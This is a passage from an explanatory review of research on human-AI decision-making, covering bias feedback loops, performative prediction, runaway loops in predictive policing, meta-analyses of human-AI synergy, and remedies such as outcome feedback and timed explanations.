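The faces experiment ran only one cycle, from people to a machine to new people. Nobody trained a second network on the new people's answers, so the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe is an inference from two separate steps, person to machine and machine to person. The other two experiments tested only the step from machine to person.

No independent team seems to have published a direct replication. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) recommends holding only a mild belief in this field's results until independent, preregistered replications agree. He also reports that fewer than 10% of the papers he had read shared their data openly. Glickman and Sharot did share theirs, and they replicated the dots and financial-manager results themselves.

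Related experiments support the idea that bias passes from machine to person. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from the proportion of dark and light cells in a sample. A simulated AI helped with 60 samples but was always wrong about one kind, and the students then judged 25 more without it. Students who had been told nothing about the AI's accuracy misjudged 29% of that kind with its help and 19% afterwards without it. They misjudged 5% and 3% of the mirror-image samples, which the AI had judged correctly.

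Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made fewer errors (13% with the AI and 7% afterwards), though the difference without the AI was not significant. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases did reduce the bias people kept. In a third, people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people working alone.

Machine suggestions can also counter an existing bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) had 782 people choose words to describe strangers' characters from their faces. Suggestions that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, while suggestions that went against them reversed the bias but had a weaker influence. Because the suggestions were on screen as people chose, the effects may reflect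 reliance on advice rather than a lasting change.

Hiring experiments described in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) found that people working with a moderately biased AI matched its racial preferences almost exactly. But *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups made up only of AIs lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups of people and AIs kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. Another experiment found preliminary signs that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed networks.

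### A simple model of repeated rounds

A little arithmetic shows what would happen if the loop did close. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose people have a bias b, a machine trained on their judgements has a bias of a × b, and people then move a fraction w of the way towards the machine. Their new bias is

b + w(ab − b) = b × (1 + w(a − 1)).

With a = 1.5 and w = 0.3, the bias grows by 15% a round, so 3 points become 6 after five rounds. With the same w, the bias stays at 3 if a is 1 and shrinks to 2.2 after five rounds if a is 0.8. The bias therefore grows only if the machine amplifies it (a > 1), and w affects only how fast it changes.

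If a share c of the training answers comes from an unbiased outside source, such as a laboratory test, the machine's bias falls to a(1 − c)b.

| Share of true answers | Change per round | Bias after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | +15% | 6.0 points |
| 20% | +6% | 4.0 points |
| 33% | 0% | 3.0 points |
| 50% | −7.5% | 2.0 points |

True answers probably help more than this, because they also make the labels less noisy. In the faces experiment, the network trained on nearly accurate labels did not amplify the bias in those labels.

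The faces experiment gives about 5 for a and 0.4 for w, which would multiply the bias by 2.6 each round. A bias of 3 points would grow to 8, then 20, then 53, but the largest possible bias is 50 points, when every answer is "sad". So a and w can't both stay constant for long, and only an experiment with several rounds could show how they change.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the faces experiment, the machine could change people's answers but not the faces. Other predictions change the outcome they predict. If a video site predicts that people will watch a video for a long time, it will show the video more prominently, and people will then watch it for longer. Researchers call this performative prediction. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data, deploy it and repeat.

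Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses when this settles down. In the simplest version,

actual outcome = part that does not depend on the model + β × prediction,

and each new prediction equals the last actual outcome. Suppose a video would hold viewers for 5 minutes without any help, and β is 0.5. A prediction of 20 minutes produces 15 minutes of viewing. Retraining then predicts 15, which produces 12.5, and the predictions approach 10. A prediction of 10 comes true, since 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, so retraining no longer changes anything.

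Retraining settles in this model if β is between −1 and 1. With β = 1.2, a prediction of 20 leads to 29, then 39.8, and keeps growing without limit. A negative β describes self-defeating forecasts, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app showed it as clear. Hardt cites a more general 2020 result by Perdomo and colleagues that retraining settles if the model's influence on the data is small compared with how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum.

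Developers can also make the predictions settle by penalising large ones. If they divide each new prediction by 1.5, the version with β = 1.2 settles at 16.7. The predictions are too low, but they still rank videos by the part that does not depend on the model, provided that β is the same for every video. If β varies, the ranking can be wrong. Without a penalty, the prediction for a video settles at 10 minutes if the part that does not depend on the model is 5 minutes and β is 0.5, but at 13.3 minutes if that part is 4 minutes and β is 0.7.

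A settled model can therefore be accurate about a situation it helped to create. The same problem arises when a company trains a model on decisions that staff made with the previous model's help. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) point out that if staff improve on the model's suggestions, each version is better than the last until staff have nothing to add, but if they make the suggestions worse, quality falls with each version. The model ends up agreeing with the staff in both cases, so the company can't tell from their agreement whether decisions have improved or worsened.

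An experiment by Sühr and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. They asked 1,408 people to choose which items to pack for the greatest value within a weight limit, with suggestions from models of varying quality. People improved on the suggestions at many levels of quality, although some submitted packings worse than the suggestion they were given. Paying for performance made no difference. The researchers estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the maximum value, but they calculated this from a single round and did not retrain any model on the participants' answers.

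### Patrols that produce their own records

Predictive policing programs use crime records to decide where to send officers, who then produce new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each of two areas. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the area it stands for. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. As with the bail records, nobody learns what would have happened under the other choice, which here means patrolling the other area.

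If crime is equally common in both areas, the system never detects this. The long-run split of patrols is random, with odds that depend only on the starting records. With one ball of each colour to start, every split is equally likely.

Now suppose that a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. For patrols to be proportional to crime, B should get 52.4% of them. If patrols start evenly split, B produces 52.4% of the new records. But once B gets 52.4% of the patrols because of those records, it produces 54.8% of the new records, and at 90% of patrols it produces 90.8%. B's share of new records always exceeds its share of patrols, and Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

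In this model, B can take a very long time to get nearly all the patrols, because its records grow roughly like A's raised to the power 1.1. If both start with the same number, A's records have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B gets 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, early luck would matter more than the difference in crime.

The split changes much faster if crime rates differ more and the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use and discarding 1% of records a day. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols went to the area with more drug use, which should have had 56.7% of them. The real records were already badly skewed, with 609 incidents in that area and 7 in a randomly chosen one, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high.

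Residents' crime reports provide outside information because they don't depend on where police patrol. If reports track true crime and count as much as patrols' own discoveries, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example, only slightly above the correct 52.4%. In Oakland, the same formula gives the busier area about 60% instead of 56.7%. Including reports stops the feedback loop from running away but leaves a modest bias.

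The proposed correction discards some of the crimes that patrols find. If A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%, the system keeps each crime found in A with a probability of 10% and each crime found in B with a probability of 90%. When crime is equally common in both areas, they then contribute equally, since 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9. Giving each record less weight the more often police visit the area would have a similar effect without discarding data. Crimes reported by residents don't need this filtering.

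The correction filters the prediction program's input and requires no change to the program. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts from past incidents alone, it brought the predictions close to the correct split on average, though they stayed noisy. The correction can't help with an area that police never visit. It may also fail if residents of some areas report fewer crimes, or if officers notice more in some places than in others. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is uneven.

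### From laboratory loops to deployed systems

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation that found PredPol's predictions disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A feedback loop could have caused this, but so could records that were skewed before the software was introduced. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to know where officers went and how later predictions changed. The urn model also holds crime fixed, whereas patrols may deter crime, which would tend to lower later crime records in the patrolled areas.

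The laboratory experiments probably exaggerate some parts of the loop. Participants judged hundreds of similar items in a row, with one machine and little other information. A doctor eventually learns how some patients fared, and talks to colleagues who may use a different system. But doctors may also use the same system for years. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

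It is harder to judge how bias passes from people back to the machine, because developers rarely train on one group's answers alone. Language models learn from a mixture of old and new human text, machine-written text and people's ratings. Hardt notes that repeated training on generated text can make models degenerate, but that fresh or accumulated real data can keep them stable. However, if most human text shares a bias, adding more of it will stop a model from drifting further without removing the bias.

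Organisations that retrain a machine on their own staff's decisions are closer to the simple model, and they can measure its parts. They could hide the machine's output in a random sample of cases, as Dane County did with its risk score, to see how much it changes people's decisions. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify diagnoses, or following up patients, before using doctors' decisions as training data. If that costs too much, a company can train only on cases where it has good reason to think the decision was right, although those may be the easy ones.

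## When combined decisions beat the better of the two

An experimenter can find out whether a machine helps people by comparing people who have it with people who don't, but must also test the machine alone to find out whether the people add anything. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments with all three measurements and found 106 that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with a machine did better than people alone, but worse than either the people alone or the machine alone, whichever was better.

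### What an average of −0.23 means

The 106 experiments gave 370 comparisons, based on different measures of performance such as accuracy, error or quality. To average them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each one to a Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical score lies from the average).

On average, the combination of person and machine scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 percentage points, that is a shortfall of 2.3 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a random result from the combination beats a random result from the better of the two about 44% of the time.

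| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against person alone (augmentation) | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two (synergy) | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where the person alone was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

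Creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, gave significantly better results than decision tasks, where they choose from a fixed set of options. But there were only 34 effect sizes for creation tasks, and their true average could easily be zero. Results also varied between experiments far more than chance would explain, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular system.

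The biggest factor was whether people or the AI did better alone. In two of the tasks, people used the same interface with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. In classifying pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone.

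Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A rough calculation, which assumes that human and AI errors were independent, supports this. Only the person or only the AI was right on about 48% of the hotel reviews, and people using the AI got about 60% of those right. For the birds, the figures were 36% and about 86%.

Part of the pattern can be explained without such insight, though. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and people often give a machine's output too little weight. Someone who mostly keeps their own answers will score about as well as they would alone, which is close to the baseline if they are better than the AI and below it if they are worse.

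### Do the results apply to newer systems?

Most of the AI in these experiments was not generative, and all of it is now old. Results may have improved over the period, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

The improvement does not seem to have lasted. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone released a new meta-analysis, in *AutoAnalysis*, that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the old one. It combines 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The average effect is 0.53 for augmentation (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61) and −0.35 for synergy (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure is worse than the old one, but the intervals overlap too much to say that anything has changed.

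AI agents did nearly all the work for this update, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and an early mistake by an agent would affect every later stage. The figure for synergy also comes from just 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. The update excludes work that has not been peer-reviewed, so it probably provides little evidence about the newest models.

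It is still better evidence about current systems than the 2024 average. The older results also give a reason to expect a negative figure. As AI improves, it outperforms people in more tasks, and adding a person lowered performance most in tasks where AI was already better.

The results of both meta-analyses depend on the tasks that researchers chose. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, reviewed recent studies of reliance and argued that the field largely neglects realistic decisions. This neglect could make people look less useful than they are. Someone paid to judge a stranger's hotel review sees only the same text as the machine, whereas a nurse may know something about a patient that nobody has written down. But people at work are also busier than participants in an experiment, and may check the machine's output less.

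Conversation may work better than one-way advice. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Working with a chatbot raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone. People working with GPT-4o were also more accurate than GPT-4o alone, which scored 71%.

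People improved even on questions the AI could not answer alone, so these gains did not come just from copying. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment with 1,621 people, in which the AI gave advice and an explanation but people could not reply. In that experiment, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

The comparison between the two datasets was not randomised, and their tasks differed. Some of the gain from conversation might come from giving the model several attempts, which a program could do without a person. But skill at working with the AI was partly separate from skill at answering the questions. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the AI had did better with it, though no better alone.

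### Learning from outcomes

Participants in these experiments rarely had a chance to learn when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first released in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what participants could have learned in each. In a typical study, people made 30 decisions in one session, without practice, and never found out the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback (the correct answer after each case).

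| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues estimate that synergy was 0.34 higher with feedback than without it (−0.01 to 0.69), which is weak evidence of a difference. The evidence is stronger for studies in which the AI explained its answers, where feedback was associated with an increase of 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

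This makes sense, because an explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not the answer is right, so people need to see some outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a plausible one. But the best result in the table comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks that are easier to learn, although the direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each feature recorded in the original meta-analysis.

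The estimate could also be too low, because most studies average performance over the whole session, including the early decisions people made before they had learned anything. Berger and colleagues had data on individual decisions from three studies and found that people moved towards a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from.

Feedback is easy to give in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the answers, but it is slow in breast screening and often impossible in bail decisions.

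### No rule is safe everywhere

A formula can often combine the two judgements better than people do, but no fixed formula is safe in every situation. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider yes-or-no questions on which the person and the machine each give a calibrated probability. They prove that any fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into one answer will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one.

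An example with 125 cases shows how this can happen.

| Cases | Person's probability of yes | Machine's probability of yes | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 90% | All yes |
| 10 | 40% | 90% | All no |
| 10 | 90% | 40% | All no |
| 15 | 40% | 40% | 10 yes, 5 no |

The person and the machine each give a 90% chance of yes in 100 cases, of which 90 are yes, and a 40% chance in 25 cases, of which 10 are yes. Both are therefore calibrated, and each is right in 105 of the 125 cases, or 84%.

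Averaging the two probabilities gives 65% in the 20 cases where they differ, so the rule answers yes and is wrong every time. It gets 95 cases right overall, or 76%, which is worse than either side alone. Following the more confident side gives the same result. Overall accuracy doesn't help choose between the two sides either, because each is right 84% of the time.

A rule that answers yes only when both sides lean towards yes would score 92% in this example, but it would fail in other situations. Its success depends on how often each side is right given the other's forecast, which calibration does not show. Events forecast at 90% happen 90% of the time overall, but in this example they never happen when the other side's forecast is 40%.

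The theorem's one exception is that following a calibrated forecaster is always safe when the forecast is exactly 0% or 100%. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one side decide and using the other only to catch obvious errors. People who feel certain are often wrong, however, which means few of them would be calibrated.

This result means that combining judgements successfully requires something beyond two calibrated forecasts, such as independent errors or past data on how the human and the machine behave together. It does not mean that combining usually fails. Methods for learning to defer use past data of this kind.

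### Correcting each other's errors

Campagner and colleagues state the requirement in terms of disagreements. Human correction holds if the machine is wrong more often than right when the final decision follows the person against the machine. Algorithmic correction holds if the person is wrong more often than right when the decision follows the machine against the person. If the pair never changes an answer on which both agree, it achieves synergy exactly when both conditions hold.

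Under the same assumption, only one of the conditions needs checking when one side is more accurate. If the machine is better, the combined decision beats it only when correct human overrides, as in Meehl's broken-leg cases, outnumber wrong ones.

When people also change answers that both sides had agreed on, there is a more general test. For synergy,

successful overrides − wrong overrides > agreed right answers dropped − agreed wrong answers dropped,

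and the equivalent must hold for the cases in which the person switches to the machine's answer.

Campagner and colleagues checked these conditions in seven clinical datasets, including the knee scans and colorectal videos described earlier. The last two columns of this table come from their counts.

| Study | Doctor at first | AI | Final | Right advice accepted when the doctor was wrong | Wrong advice resisted when the doctor was right |
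|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Bowel lesions (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Colorectal videos | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

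Combined decisions beat both the doctors and the AI in only the last three, and in all three the doctors were at first slightly more accurate than the AI. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis. In the other four, the AI was better and human correction did not improve on it.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. That may well happen when doctors defer to the AI, but the counts suggest that doctors in the four studies without synergy deferred too little. Those who had started with the right answer resisted wrong advice at least 85% of the time, more often than in the colorectal study, which did achieve synergy. But doctors in the four studies also rejected a lot of right advice, so their overrides did more harm than good.

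Seven studies are also too few to separate the effect of the AI's strength from the effects of other differences between the studies. For example, synergy appeared in both studies that used a real AI but in only one of the five that used a simulated one.

### When the machine's quality is uncertain

People often start using a new model before anyone knows how good it is at their task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of benefiting from such a model. Their standard is augmentation, which is easier to meet than synergy, but they require it at every level of model quality that the person considers plausible.

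Suppose a scientist predicts the results of experiments. The scientist can get any number of predictions from a model and compare them with their own, but running experiments to check the model is expensive. Byun and Wilder's rule starts with the scientist's prediction and adds a small multiple of the part of the model's prediction that the scientist's does not account for.

This is certain to reduce the average squared error if the model follows the truth at least a little and the two sides' errors are not positively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, an improvement is guaranteed only when

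largest plausible covariance of the errors < lowest plausible covariance of the model's predictions with the truth × share of the variance in the person's predictions that is error.

Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. If the model's covariance with the truth is at least 0.5 and error makes up 40% of the variance in the scientist's predictions, the guarantee holds as long as the covariance between their errors is no more than 0.20. For a better scientist, whose error makes up 10% of the variance, the limit falls to 0.05. The guarantee therefore allows less overlap in errors when the scientist is more accurate.

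If the scientist knew how good the model was, none of this would be a problem, and they could benefit from any information in its predictions that was new to them. The same shared-evidence problem arises in the model by Amin and colleagues, but here it harms even someone who reasons perfectly.

Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions. The correlation was 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. They then tried prompts that asked the models to think differently from people, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that case, a prompt for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation to −0.34, and the combined predictions had about 6% less error than the best use of people's predictions alone.

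### Which remedies work?

Many researchers have tried to improve how people rely on machine output by changing what the machine shows or when it shows it. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected synergy. In the 2026 update, explanations were associated with greater augmentation, but the studies that used them may have differed in other ways.

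University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes experiments in which 89 people worked with seven artificial advisers of varying ability. Participants gave too much weight to their own opinions, even after being told how good they and the adviser were, and they lost the most with the best advisers. They could accept that an adviser was better in general and still believe it was wrong about a particular case.

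Better timing seems to help more. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people solved 30 problems with a simulated AI, saw the right answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors made diagnoses. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason then tried giving help only when trust was high or low.

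| Remedy | Effect when the person and the AI disagreed |
|---|---|
| Explanation supporting the AI, when trust was below 5 | Under-reliance fell by 13% to 31%, and accuracy rose by 10% to 19% |
| Explanation of why the AI might be wrong, when trust was above 8 | Over-reliance fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20% |
| Either explanation, shown every time | Smaller benefits, and sometimes worse results than no explanation |
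| A forced 10-second pause after the advice, when trust was above 8 | Less over-reliance and better accuracy |
| A 10-second "AI is thinking" message before the advice, when trust was below 5 | No clear benefit |

These are the largest effects among the remedies compared here, but each condition had only 20 or 30 people. When people saw a supporting explanation, they also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so part of its effect may come from the wait. The system also needs a measure of how much the person trusts it. Participants reported their trust after every problem, which few people would do at work, and attempts to infer it from their behaviour were not accurate enough.

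Another option is to show the advice only on request. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, 80 people could request the AI's answer. They did so in about 27% of cases and tended to follow it. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed advice that would have corrected their own. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice was always shown.

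In another experiment, with 86 people, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Again, accuracy was not significantly different from when the advice was on the screen from the start.

| Share of all cases | Advice shown from the start | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejects right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Person accepts wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
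| Person and AI make the same mistake, so no advice appears | – | 1.92% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying or withholding advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. That describes the experiment with advice on request fairly well, but in this one both measured rates fell. Those rates leave out the cases in the last row, where the person's first answer matched the AI's wrong one and nothing prompted them to look again. With those cases included, people ended up with the AI's wrong answer 2.82% of the time, more than when they saw all the advice.

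People who saw advice only after a disagreement were right 93.17% of the time, slightly more than the AI alone. The person and the AI were both wrong at first in 1.92% of cases, so settling every disagreement correctly would have raised accuracy to about 98%.

Outcome feedback may be the most promising remedy, but it is the least tested, because the evidence for it comes from comparing different studies. Srinivasan and Thomason gave feedback to everyone, so their results can't show how much the feedback contributed. Their extra explanations may work less well for people who never learn the right answers.

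Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with significantly more synergy, though the association may not be causal.

### Is synergy the right goal?

Synergy concerns only performance on what the experimenter measured, and organisations usually want other things too. Ferrario and colleagues object that a person and machine can achieve synergy while making decisions less fair, exhausting the person or leaving nobody clearly accountable. An average can also hide harm to a small group. If accuracy rises by 2 points for 90% of patients and falls by 8 points for the other 10%, overall accuracy still rises by 1 point.

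Even when a combined decision is more accurate, the gain may not justify the extra effort. The face-matching pairs beat the AI by 0.67 percentage points, or about one extra correct answer in every 150 checks. If a check takes ten seconds, each extra correct answer takes 25 minutes of someone's time. That could be worthwhile at a border but not at a supermarket checkout. Ferrario and colleagues recommend aiming for "efficient complementarity", which accounts for both the size of the gain and the effort it requires.

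A lack of synergy can also be acceptable. If a machine never made a mistake, no pair could beat it, and a person who always followed it would decide reliably. Vaccaro and colleagues add that a person may be worth including to guard against rare but disastrous errors, even if the machine is more accurate on average. Where the law or ethics requires a person to decide, they consider augmentation a suitable measure.

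Synergy is still worth measuring, even if it isn't the only goal. Ferrario and colleagues themselves would keep it as one piece of evidence that a pair is reliable, alongside checks on fairness, training and accountability. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues for making synergy an explicit engineering goal, with the pair compared against whichever of the person or the model does better alone. It reports that people's errors were more like the model's when they had its help. An improvement over people working alone could hide that loss of independence.

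Fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes in the 2026 update come with a test of the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the people added anything. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and the article recommends randomised tests of the person, the AI and the combination. A hospital legally required to keep a doctor in charge would learn from such a test how much the requirement raises or lowers accuracy. It could then decide whether to train the doctors, change what they see, or give them different cases.
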